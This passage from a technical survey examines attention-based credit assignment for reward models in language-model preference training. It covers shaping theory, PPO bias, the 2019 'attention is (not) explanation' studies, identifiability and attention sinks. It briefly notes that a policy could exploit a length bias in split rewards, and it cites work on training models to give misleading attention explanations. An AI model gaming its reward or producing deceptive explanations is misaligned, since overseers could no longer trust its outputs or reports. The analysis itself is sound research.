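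Changing the total reward can change the best policy a lot. In the formula behind DPO, that policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $\exp(R/c)$, where $c$ is the strength of the penalty. With $c = 0.5$, a response that scores 1 point higher than another has its relative probability multiplied by about 7, and doubling the scores raises that factor to about 55. Chan's experiments avoided this problem by mixing the two rewards so that the total stayed at $R$.

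### The same goal at different speeds

Two splits can have the same best policy and still differ greatly in how long training takes to find it. Arjona-Medina's team demonstrated this with a task in which an agent makes 20 moves on a grid and only the first two matter. The right pair loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other pair earns 50 immediately and nothing later.

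The team compared RUDDER with several forms of potential-based shaping. RUDDER trains a network to predict the return and rewards each step for the change in the prediction. The team built the shaping potentials from RUDDER's redistribution, so both approaches used similar information. RUDDER still learned faster, and its lead grew exponentially with the delay before the final reward.

RUDDER's advantage was smaller on more complicated tasks. PPO with RUDDER finished with a higher average score than ordinary PPO on 29 of 52 Atari games and a lower one on the other 23. The team chose four games with long delays for a closer comparison, and RUDDER did considerably better on those. The team also warns that redistribution can introduce spurious rewards.

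They define the ideal split as one that leaves no expected reward for later, so that each action gets all its credit at once. Let $q(s_t,a_t)$ be the expected return after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The ideal reward for that action is, on average,

$$q(s_t, a_t) - q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

For a language model, the ideal split assigns each token the change in expected score when the model writes it. In the first section's film review, this put most of the blame on "but", a word that hardly affected the score itself, so the ideal split is not a faithful account of how the reward model scored the review.

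### What reaches each token

The equal-totals argument counts rewards from the start of the response. PPO, however, judges each token by the rewards from that token onwards. Without discounting, the reward-to-go under a split is

$$G_t = R \sum_{k \ge t} w_k = R\,M_t$$

Under ABC, $M_t$ is the attention mass from token $t$ to the end. If part of the score stays at the end, as in ABC's mixture, the formula becomes $G_t = R\,[(1-\beta) + \beta M_t]$. Chan and colleagues don't state either formula, but both follow from adding up their rewards.

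For a response of four tokens with a score of 4 and $\beta = 1$, four possible splits give:

| Split | Shares | Reward-to-go at tokens 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Mostly late | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.4 |
| All on the last token | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| All on the first token | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |

The first token's reward-to-go is always the full score. Putting the whole score on the last token reproduces the sparse reward, and attention that falls mostly on the end of a response comes close to it. If the whole score is on the first token, later tokens get zero whether the response was good or bad. The best policy is the same in all four rows, but in the last row PPO cannot learn what to write after the first token.

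If $M_t$ depended only on a token's position, the main effect would be weaker training towards the end of the response. If the score is split evenly over 100 tokens, the last token's reward-to-go contains only 1% of it. The KL penalty still applies to that token at full strength, so the reference model has far more influence over the last token than over the first.

### Rewards that later tokens change

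Attention depends on more than position, which biases the update. The following argument is derived from the policy gradient and is not a published result about ABC.

The policy gradient in its basic form multiplies each token's term, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, by the total reward of the response. Most algorithms leave out the rewards that came before the token. Normally this is safe, because the choice of token $t$ can't affect a reward that the agent already has. For any such earlier reward $r_k$,

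$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; r_k\big] = 0$$

If the past reward $r_k$ is the same whichever token comes next, its contribution to the update averages to zero over the possible next tokens, because their probabilities always sum to 1. Leaving out past rewards then removes noise without changing the average update.

Under ABC, an earlier token's reward is $\alpha_k R$, and both factors depend on what the language model writes afterwards. The earlier reward is no longer the same for every choice of token $t$, so the average above is generally not zero. By leaving it out, PPO ignores part of the effect of choosing that token. The missing part of the gradient is

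$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,(1 - M_t)\,R\big]$$

Suppose a two-token response begins with "Great", and the language model must choose between "film" and "stuff" (these numbers are invented, with $\beta = 1$):

| Second token | Score | Attention on "Great" | Attention on the second token | Reward for "Great" | Reward-to-go at the second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
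| film | 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| stuff | 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

"Great film" has the higher score, but PPO will make "stuff" more likely after "Great". Choosing "film" raises the reward for "Great" by 2.25 points, and the update for "film" leaves out that gain. The value network can't correct this, because it makes its forecast before the choice, so PPO subtracts the same amount for both words. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't help either, since every setting gives the same average advantage once the forecasts are accurate.

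The equal-totals result still holds in this example. A policy that always writes "Great film" has the highest average reward, but the algorithm moves away from it because PPO's updates rely on returns from the middle of the response, and the result guarantees equal returns only from the start.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, give the closest published treatment. They extend the shaping theorem to potentials that can depend on anything, including the whole history of training. Their condition for keeping the best policy is that, at every step $t$ of an episode that ends at step $N$, the quantity

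$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N-t}\,\Phi_N - \Phi_t\big]$$

must not depend on the action at that step. For ABC's mixture, the potential can be zero at the end, with $\Phi_t = \beta R(1 - M_t)$ before it. The condition then requires the expected rewards of the earlier tokens to be the same whichever token comes next, which isn't true of attention. Failing the condition doesn't prove that the best policy changes, because it is sufficient but not necessary.

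Forbes and colleagues also propose a way to make an arbitrary bonus safe, which is to add it during the episode and subtract the total at the last step. ABC's mixture similarly gives part of the score early and reduces the final reward by the same amount. But their proof assumes that the reward for a step doesn't depend on later actions, an assumption that ABC breaks. They say that the proof can't cover measures such as empowerment, which depends partly on what the agent could do next.

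A more faithful split doesn't necessarily reduce the bias. In the earlier example with two phrases, writing B after A raised the score by 4, but the Shapley value gives B only 3 points. The fourth goes to A, whose credit rises from 1 to 2 because of B, and the update for B ignores it. RED gives B all 4 points because its potential depends only on the text so far. Arjona-Medina's team preferred to reward the change from one prediction to the next for a related reason. They warn that attribution methods that look at later steps can produce rewards with high variance.

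Even a uniform split has this bias when responses vary in length. Suppose a response could stop at token 10 or continue to token 20 and get the same score either way. The reward-to-go at token 10 is 1/10 of the score if it stops and 11/20 if it continues. Training would therefore favour the longer response when the score is positive and the shorter one when it is negative, and a language model could learn to exploit this.

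Using the full return for every token would remove the bias, but the split would then have no effect on training. GRPO in its usual form gives every token the same advantage, based on the response's total reward, so dividing that total differently doesn't change the advantages. The split can influence training only if the algorithm treats earlier and later rewards differently.

It is unclear how much harm the bias does in practice. Keeping more of the score at the end reduces the bias, and in the "Great film" example PPO favors the right word once $\beta$ is below about 0.44. But Chan's team got better results on film reviews as they raised $\beta$, so the benefits of a dense reward must have outweighed any harm from the bias on that task. The bias could also help explain why ABC did worse than the sparse reward in Li and colleagues' question-answering experiments, though nobody has tested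 this.

### The zero point

The bias also depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. Shifting that point adds a constant $c$ to every score. With a sparse reward, the constant does not bias the policy gradient, because every possible token gains the same amount. Under a split, token $t$'s reward changes by $w_t c$ and its reward-to-go by $M_t c$. If $M_t$ differs between two possible tokens, the constant favours one of them.

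In the "Great film" example, subtracting 3 from both scores leaves "film" with 1 and "stuff" with 0. The reward-to-go at the second token is then 0.25 for "film" and 0 for "stuff", so PPO trains the language model to choose "film". It trains the model to choose "stuff" whenever the scores are less than 2.5 points below their original values. Two reward models that agree on every comparison could therefore train a language model in opposite directions.

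When scores are high, the attention-based reward favours tokens that draw attention to themselves and the text after them, but when scores are negative, it favours tokens that leave attention on earlier text. The value network can learn the constant's average effect at each point in the response, but it can't remove the differences in that effect between possible next tokens.

Subtracting the average score for the same prompt from each score, as GRPO does, would remove the arbitrary constant. If "Great film" and "Great stuff" were equally common, their average would be 3.5 and their new scores +0.5 and −0.5. The reward-to-go would be +0.125 for "film" and −0.375 for "stuff", which is the right order. Because attention weights are never negative, every token in an above-average response would then have a reward-to-go of at least zero. But when two responses are both above average, the one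 with the lower score could still have the higher reward-to-go if more of its attention were on the later tokens.

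## Swap and erasure tests in text classifiers

Chan's team divided the reward among words according to their attention weights, without checking whether the heavily weighted words had produced the score. Other researchers had run such checks in 2019 on text classifiers much smaller than a reward model. They disagreed about what the results meant, and Huang and colleagues still treated the question as unsettled in 2026.

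Most of these classifiers have three parts. An encoder turns each word into a vector $h_i$, one attention layer gives each vector a weight $\alpha_i$, and a final layer turns the weighted sum into a prediction:

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_i \alpha_i h_i + b\Big)$$

The weights sum to 1, and $\theta$ and $b$ are learned. The encoder is usually a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text word by word in both directions. Each word's vector can therefore contain information from any other word.

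### Attention against measured effects

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They trained classifiers to recognise sentiment, news topics, drug side effects, and diagnoses in hospital records. They also trained models to answer questions and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

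They compared attention with two measures. Leave-one-out deletes a word, runs the model again and records how far the prediction moves. The gradient measures how sharply the prediction responds to a small change in the word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. To compare how these measures and attention ranked the words, they used Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

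| Task | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradient, no mixing between words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Short sentiment sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Business or world news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
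| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Where a range is given, it covers the averages for the two predicted classes. On film reviews, a $\tau$ of 0.30 means that attention and leave-one-out ranked about 65% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing. Attention was therefore only weakly related to the measured effects.

The last column comes from a simpler encoder that computes each word's vector from that word alone. Its attention weights agreed with the gradient much better than the LSTM's did. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM causes the weaker agreement, because each of its vectors mixes information from many words, while the heat-map shows each weight as if it belonged to a single word.

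"Attention is not Explanation" doesn't treat the gradient or leave-one-out as the truth about a model. But those two measures agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average, except on the sentence-inference task. Long texts also contain many irrelevant words whose importance ranking is mostly noise, which lowers $\tau$. That noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradient and leave-one-out, but it didn't do so to the same extent.

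Jain and Wallace concede that attention might still identify the few most important words and be unreliable only for the rest. This matters for ABC because it gives most of the reward to the few words with the largest weights.

### Swapping the weights

An attention swap changes the attention weights but keeps the vectors the same. Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. This change was often small, even when one word held most of the attention. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

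They then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 for classifiers and 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to 0.69. In the hostile review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01.

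The diabetes task was an exception. When the record indicated diabetes, changing the attention weights changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words were near-certain signs of the disease.

The formula for the prediction shows why so many swaps are harmless. Because the weights sum to 1, the total before the sigmoid is a weighted average of one score per word, as Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out:

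$$\theta \cdot \sum_i \alpha_i h_i + b = \sum_i \alpha_i\, p_i, \qquad p_i = \theta \cdot h_i + b$$

Here $p_i$ is the score the text would get if all the attention were on word $i$. Suppose a classifier reads "The film was dull" (the numbers are invented, and negative scores indicate a negative review):

| Word | Original weight | Swapped weight | Word's own score, mixing encoder | Word's own score, no mixing |
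|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0.80 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| film | 0.10 | 0.10 | −2.1 | 0.1 |
| was | 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.2 | 0.0 |
| dull | 0.80 | 0.05 | −2.3 | −2.8 |

With the mixing encoder, the swap moves the total from −2.26 to −2.04 and the probability of a positive review from 0.09 to 0.12. Without mixing, the total goes from −2.23 to −0.13 and the probability from 0.10 to 0.47. The swap is the same in both cases, with a divergence of about 0.40, but it does little with mixing because the encoder has already copied the negative signal from "dull" into every vector. A weighted average can't leave the range of the numbers it averages, so no set of weights could move the mixing encoder's total outside −2.3 to −2.0.

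But "dull" is still the reason for the verdict in both models. Deleting the word would change all four vectors in the mixing model, and the review would no longer look negative. The original weights therefore identified the right word and still failed the swap test. A harmless swap shows that the prediction didn't depend on where the attention fell, but the attended word may still have had an effect. Jain and Wallace's low correlations are therefore better evidence against attention-based credit than their swaps are.

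Tutek and Šnajder checked how similar individual words' scores are in trained LSTM classifiers. They converted each word's score into a probability for the class the model had correctly chosen. A neutral word should get about 0.5, but the average over all words was 0.71 on the short sentiment sentences and 0.89 on business or world news.

They then retrained the classifiers with a penalty on the distance between a word's vector and the word's input. The averages fell to 0.59 and 0.62. Shuffling the weights now lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 18.0 points on the sentiment sentences instead of 5.0, and by 14.6 points on the news instead of 3.9. With the learned weights in place, the new classifiers scored less than a point below the old ones. Tutek and Šnajder claim only that the penalty makes attention more faithful.

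Their figures also show that swaps can hurt performance in an ordinary LSTM. On film reviews, shuffling lowered the score by 13.4 points. In preliminary runs with deeper encoders, the loss shrank to 3.8 points with two recurrent layers and 1.4 with three, apparently because more layers spread the information further. Reward models have dozens of layers, but these are not recurrent.

### Erasing the most attended sentences

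In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), Li, Monroe and Jurafsky proposed erasure as a general method that could be applied to whole words or to parts of a model's internal vectors. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith used it inside the attention layer. They set a chosen weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again. The word that the weight applied to stayed in the text, as did any trace of it in other vectors.

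They chose this as the lowest standard that attention might meet. The weights only had to rank the vectors that the attention layer received, not explain how the model used the original words.

Their classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of film, product and business reviews. The main design attends to the words within each sentence and then to the sentences, and Serrano and Smith erased sentences. The table gives the percentage of texts whose predicted class changed:

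| Dataset | Erasing the most attended sentence | Erasing a random other sentence | Neither erasure changed the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2 | 1.8 | 89.6 |
| IMDb | 14.4 | 3.6 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 10.3 | 5.4 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 10.4 | 3.4 | 87.7 |

Erasing the most attended sentence changed the decision two to five times as often as erasing a random one, so the weights contained information about importance. But in more than four texts out of five, neither erasure changed the decision, although most of these texts had only a few sentences. Serrano and Smith think this is because any one of several sentences is often enough to determine the topic or rating.

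They also measured how far each erasure moved the model's full set of class probabilities. The most attended sentence nearly always had a larger effect than the random one, but even when its weight was higher by 0.4, the two effects were often almost equal. This matters for ABC because it uses the size of a weight, not just its rank. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 0.4 between two tokens would move 40% of the score from one to the other, perhaps with no matching difference in their effects.

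In a harder test, Serrano and Smith erased vectors one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the predicted class changed. With a good ranking, the class should change after few erasures. They compared the attention order with a random order and two others, one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight and one based on that gradient multiplied by the weight.

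The attention order usually needed fewer erasures than a random order but more than the gradient order. Sixteen of the models had an encoder that mixed words, and in ten of those the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order on more than half of the texts. In all sixteen, the gradient order needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Ordering words by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight often did slightly better than using the gradient alone.

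The product of the gradient and the attention weight works well because it is proportional to what the word's vector adds to the total. In the four-word example, the gradient with respect to a word's weight is proportional to $p_i$, the word's own score, so multiplying it by the weight gives a value proportional to $\alpha_i p_i$, the word's contribution.

Attention weights were better for picking out a single vector than for ranking a set of them. In 14 of the 24 models, erasing the vector ranked first by attention changed the decision more often than erasing the one ranked first by the gradient. The combined measure's top-ranked vector did better than attention's in all 24. These results give some support to the possibility, left open by Jain and Wallace, that attention is more reliable at the top of the list.

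The encoder mattered as much as in Jain and Wallace's results. In flat models, which attend to every word of a text at once, a classifier with a recurrent encoder could keep its decision after a large fraction of the words had been erased, well beyond those with noticeable weights. Decisions changed sooner if the encoder mixed only neighbouring words. With no encoder, they changed much sooner, and attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient or better. In the example, erasing "dull" from the model without mixing leaves a total of +0.05, which changes the verdict. Erasing it from the mixing model leaves −2.1, and erasing any more weights will not change the verdict.

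Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe guide to it. They caution that a change in the predicted class is a coarse measure of importance, and that they tested only the last attention layer of each model. They also did not test multi-head attention, which current reward models use.

### Weights that a trained model would produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the low correlations convincing but criticized the swaps. Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the part of the model that computes them, then searched for new weights for each text separately. The average film review in the data has 179 words and the prediction is a single number, so unsurprisingly, very different weights could produce the same number. Nobody had shown that a trained model would use such weights. Jain and Wallace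 acknowledge that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the model's attention layer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests that take the whole model into account. The first forced the LSTM classifier to give every word equal weight during training. This lowered F1 by less than 0.01 on the two news tasks, so learned attention had contributed almost nothing to performance there. Being able to swap the attention weights on those tasks without changing the predictions is therefore not evidence about attention, and they left the tasks out of the later tests.

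Next they retrained the ordinary model with eight different random seeds to measure how much attention varies by chance. The weights stayed much the same on the short sentiment sentences. They varied widely on hospital records that did not indicate diabetes, which makes the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive. Similar variation in a reward model would be a problem for credit assignment, because retraining the model with a new seed would redistribute the credit even where its scores stayed the same.

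The remaining two tests belong together. In one, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the LSTM's attention weights, froze them, and made a much simpler classifier use them. The simple classifier looked at each word alone, with no access to its neighbours. In the other, they trained a second LSTM to give the same predictions as the original while attending to different words, by minimising

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

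where $a$ is the new model and $b$ the original. TVD, the total variation distance, is the difference between their predictions, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss rewards different attention. The results for both tests, as F1 scores:

| Classifier and source of its weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentiment sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, its own attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
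| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple, its own attention | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple, the LSTM's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple, the adversarial LSTM's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's attention weights helped the simple classifier on all four tasks, more than weights the classifier learned for itself. The LSTM's weights must therefore mark words that are informative on their own, whichever model uses them. This test is closer than the others to what ABC does, because ABC also uses one model's attention to train another. The result is also compatible with weak faithfulness, because weights can direct a second model to useful words without showing which words decided the first model's output.

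However, the frozen weights came from a model that had already processed the whole text, including at test time. They could therefore have carried information about that model's prediction as well as about which words were useful.

The adversarial models support both sides. On film reviews, one model's attention weights diverged from the original's by 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69. Its predictions differed from the original's by only 0.022 on average, and its F1 of 0.905 was no worse. A properly trained model can thus give nearly the same answers with very different attention. On diabetes, however, a similar divergence (0.646) lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is easy to manipulate on most of these tasks, though less so than the text-by-text search had suggested.

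The simple classifier did far worse with the same adversarial weights than with equal weights on film reviews and on the short sentences. The adversarial LSTM had evidently shifted its attention to words that carry little information by themselves and relied on its encoder to add the relevant information at those positions. The anaemia task was the exception, partly because its adversarial weights had stayed closer to the original ones. Tutek and Šnajder caution that a model trained to copy another's predictions, including its mistakes, is likely to learn similar patterns in the data, which limits how different its attention can become.

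Developers can also train a model to produce misleading attention weights without losing accuracy, as Pruthi and colleagues showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020).

### One explanation among several

Wiegreffe and Pinter also reply, more generally, that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They treat attention as one explanation of a prediction, whereas Jain and Wallace required it to be the only one, or nearly so. A review that calls a film dull, slow and badly acted gives several sufficient reasons for a negative verdict, and a heat-map that highlights one of them isn't wrong. Jain and Wallace accept that several explanations can hold at once, but they would want a model to highlight all of them.

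The reply works well for a person reading a heat-map but less well for credit assignment, which needs one number for every token. In the four-word example, the mixing model's output is almost the same whether "dull" has 80% of the attention or 5%. If both sets of weights count as acceptable explanations of that output, the choice between them is arbitrary, but it determines whether "dull" receives most of the reward or hardly any.

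Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to the swaps because the model computed the original weights, while the alternatives came from a search. That is still a reason to prefer the original weights, but it doesn't show how faithful they are.

### Different weights with exactly the same output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, turned the swap experiments into a mathematical argument. They call a head's attention weights identifiable if its output determines them uniquely. A head's output for one token is a weighted sum of the value vectors. Each value vector has $d_v$ numbers, so matching a given output imposes $d_v$ conditions on the weights, and requiring them to sum to 1 adds one more. If the text has more than $d_v + 1$ tokens, there are more weights than conditions, and infinitely many sets of weights normally give exactly the same output.

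If three tokens have the single numbers 0, 1 and 2 as their value vectors, the attention weights 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 give an output of 1.0, and so do 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. Adding any multiple of $(1, -2, 1)$ to the weights leaves their sum and the output unchanged, as long as no weight becomes negative. In BERT, the language model that Brunner's team studied, each head's value vectors have 64 numbers. With 250 input tokens, a head of that size has at least 185 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting their sum or the output.

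Alternative weights exist by this argument, but they may not differ much from the originals. If the same three tokens have weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the first weight can vary only between 0.97 and 0.985. How much the weights can vary depends on the tokens' values as well as the original weights.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, add that Brunner's proof leaves out how attention weights are computed. Any alternative weights must come from a softmax of the products of queries and keys, and the limited size of the key vectors rules many of them out. They find that attention is more identifiable than the proof implies but still not always unique. A simple count, which is not in their paper, supports this. If a head's keys stay fixed, the last token's query has $d_k$ numbers to vary, while keeping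 the output the same imposes $d_v$ conditions. These sizes are usually equal, so the head normally can't reach a continuous range of alternatives by changing only its query.

Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the attention weights that has no influence on the output and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, this removes a sharp peak of attention on punctuation in the last layers. Under ABC, such a peak would give a full stop an undeserved reward. Effective attention can contain negative numbers and need not sum to 1.

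Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, change the subtraction so that the result always sums to 1. In the classifiers from the 2019 dispute, they found that the adjusted weights gave nearly the same predictions as the originals. Substituting weights whose adjusted version was clearly different moved the predictions 10 to 80 times as far. They conclude that adjusted attention can explain predictions. However, the algebra nearly guarantees this result, because the adjustment removes exactly the differences that can't affect the output. The result also doesn't show that a position with a large adjusted weight corresponds to an influential word, because the encoder mixes the words before attention is applied.

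They also give a mistaken proof that the adjusted weights are never negative. For the weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 with values 0, 1 and 2, their adjustment gives about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. These still sum to 1 and give the same output, 0.03, but they can't be read as shares because one is negative.

*The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) uses the same word for a different question. It proves that, for networks consisting only of attention layers, the outputs over all possible inputs generally determine the rules by which the network computes its attention. Many sets of weights may still fit the output on a single text.

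Non-identifiability is a smaller problem for ABC than it may appear, because ABC reads the attention weights directly from the reward model and doesn't have to infer them from the score. However, some other weights would have produced the same score and assigned credit differently. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversarial classifiers that made nearly the same predictions as the original models with different attention weights. Two reward models could likewise give every response nearly the same score and still reward different words.

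### From classifiers to reward models

These tests used small classifiers, mostly with one attention layer and one set of weights. A reward model differs from them in some ways that suggest its attention weights would be more faithful and in others that suggest they would be less so.

The swap results are less damaging than they look, because a classifier's probability hardly moves once the model is confident, whereas a reward model's score has no such limit. Jain and Wallace's search accepted any swap that changed the probability by no more than 0.01. A change from 0.01 to 0.02 would pass, although it raises the total before the sigmoid by about 0.7, from −4.6 to −3.9. In a reward model, 0.7 points is enough to turn an even choice between two responses into a 67% preference for one. Serrano and Smith's count of class changes misses even more, because it excludes an erasure that lowers the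 model's confidence from 99% to 60%. The rank correlations are less affected, since the sigmoid compresses the effects but mostly preserves their order.

The structure of a reward model, however, suggests that changing the attention weights ABC uses could matter even less than it did in the LSTM classifiers. In those classifiers, everything the final layer receives passes through the one set of weights being tested. In a reward model, the vector at the last token has already gathered information from the response in all the earlier layers, and the last layer's attention only adds to it. Tests on large transformers are needed to settle this, and researchers running them must also decide which layers and heads to examine.

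The finding most likely to carry over to preference training is that attention agreed well with measured effects when each vector contained only its own word, but poorly after an encoder had mixed the words together. Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Tutek and Šnajder all found this, using different tests. The grid-world experiments of Ferret and colleagues are consistent with it, since attention located the true causes of a reward in a model whose step vectors contained no information from other steps. In a reward model, the vectors are heavily mixed by the last layer.

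Even perfect agreement in these tests would leave part of ABC's problem unsolved, because Jain and Wallace used the absolute size of the gradient and of the change in prediction. A word that raised the prediction therefore counted as much as one that lowered it by the same amount. Attention weights could match that ranking exactly, and ABC could still reward "dull" for lowering the score.

The effect of changing attention weights also depends on the task. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) studied why attention seems interpretable on some tasks and not on others. According to Tutek and Šnajder's summary, they could replace the learned weights without loss in classifiers that read a single text. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that question answering was harder to disturb by shuffling, since the model has to find a particular answer in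 the passage. Reward models probably fall between the two, because some prompts have one right answer, while for others quality depends on the whole response.

ABC's best result came from a reward model that classified IMDb film reviews, the same kind of text used in all three 2019 papers. If attention in that GPT-2 classifier was no more faithful than in the LSTMs, ABC succeeded with weights that ordered only about two-thirds of word pairs correctly. That is possible if the errors were mostly random, since RED also withstood random noise in its rewards. The classifier tests measured how often attention was wrong, but not whether the errors were random or systematic.

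One successful test also doesn't show that attention is faithful in general. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) tested a detector of fake speech by intervening on what the model attended to. Attention correlated with the measured effects of these interventions at 0.62 in one test condition. In another, the correlation was −0.28, which was not distinguishable from zero, although the attention maps looked equally stable in both. A developer who wants to rely on a reward model's attention would have to compare it with the measured effects of interventions on that model, using the kinds of response it will score in training.

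## What attention reveals in large transformers and reward models

A reward model with 32 layers performs attention 32 times before it outputs a score, and ABC uses the weights from only the last layer. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, writes the score in a way that shows how much this leaves out. The vector at the last token is a running total. In each layer, attention adds something to it, and then a feed-forward step, which processes each token's vector separately, adds something more. The scoring layer multiplies the final total by a fixed list of numbers, $w$, so the score is a total as well:

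$$r = w\cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(w\cdot a_\ell + w\cdot m_\ell\big) + b$$

Here $h_0$ is the last token's starting vector, $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what attention and the feed-forward step add in layer $\ell$, and $b$ is a constant. The formula treats a final rescaling of the vector as part of $w$. With 32 layers, the sum has 64 terms, and ABC's weights describe one of them.

Even that one term depends on more than the attention weights. Each head in the last layer adds $\sum_i \alpha_i c_i$ to the score, where $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight on token $i$ and $c_i$ is the amount the token adds per unit of attention. ABC uses $\alpha_i$ but ignores $c_i$, which depends on the token's value vector and on $w$.

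### Why last-layer weights can miss the cause

Suppose a head attends to two tokens. Token A has a weight of 0.8 and adds 0.1 per unit of attention, while token B has a weight of 0.2 and adds −5 per unit. For simplicity, let this head produce the whole score:

| Token | Attention weight | Adds per unit | Contribution to the score | Reward under ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.08 | −0.74 |
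| B | 0.2 | −5.0 | −1.00 | −0.18 |

The score is −0.92, and B causes all of the loss. But ABC penalizes A, the only token that helped, four times as heavily as B.

Part of the error comes from ignoring the size of the value vectors. If B added +5 per unit instead, the score would be 1.08, with 1.00 of it from B, but ABC would still give A 80% of the reward. The rest comes from ignoring sign. A value vector can raise or lower the score depending on its direction, but an attention weight is always positive. "Superb" and "dull" could therefore have equal weights and equally long value vectors but opposite effects. Averaging over heads also distorts credit, because a head that barely affects the score counts as much as one that largely determines it.

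Multiplying each weight by $c_i$ would correct both errors for the last layer. It would take little extra computation, since the reward model already computes the value vectors. Serrano and Smith got their best ranking in small classifiers in much the same way, by multiplying the gradient by the attention weight.

Attention sinks are one case in which a large weight makes a small contribution. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines sinks as tokens that receive a lot of attention but contain little information. The usual explanation is that the softmax forces a head's weights to sum to 1 even when the text contains nothing relevant to that head, so the surplus collects on a few tokens. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token gets the most attention in 98% of heads. Sinks also form on punctuation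 and other tokens with little meaning. In BERT, many early heads attend to the marker that opens the text, middle heads to the marker that separates its parts, and late heads to full stops.

ABC discards the attention on the prompt, which removes the sink at the start of the text. It keeps any sinks inside the response, such as punctuation marks, and increases their shares when it rescales the remaining attention. AttentionPO's correction for the first token of each response doesn't address these later sinks either.

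A sink can also affect the score indirectly, by drawing attention away from other tokens. If a developer erased token A from the attention step and rescaled the remaining weights, B's weight would rise from 0.2 to 1 and the score would fall from −0.92 to −5. This would credit A with 4.08 points, although nearly all of that effect comes from A keeping attention away from B. Replacing A with another filler token that draws the same attention would hardly change the score. A large measured effect can therefore be real but still be weak evidence of what A contributed to the response.

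Even after correcting for value vectors and sinks, the last layer's weights wouldn't show how earlier layers mix information. "Dull" can therefore influence the score by two hidden routes. The last token might attend to "dull" in layer 12, add the effect to its running total, and attend to something else in layer 32, in which case ABC misses the influence. Or the full stop might pick up the information from "dull" in layer 12 and the last token might then get it from the full stop, in which case ABC credits the full stop. *SCAR* makes a similar objection to ABC, that much of the processing that determines the reward happens in the intermediate layers.

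### Learning which heads to trust

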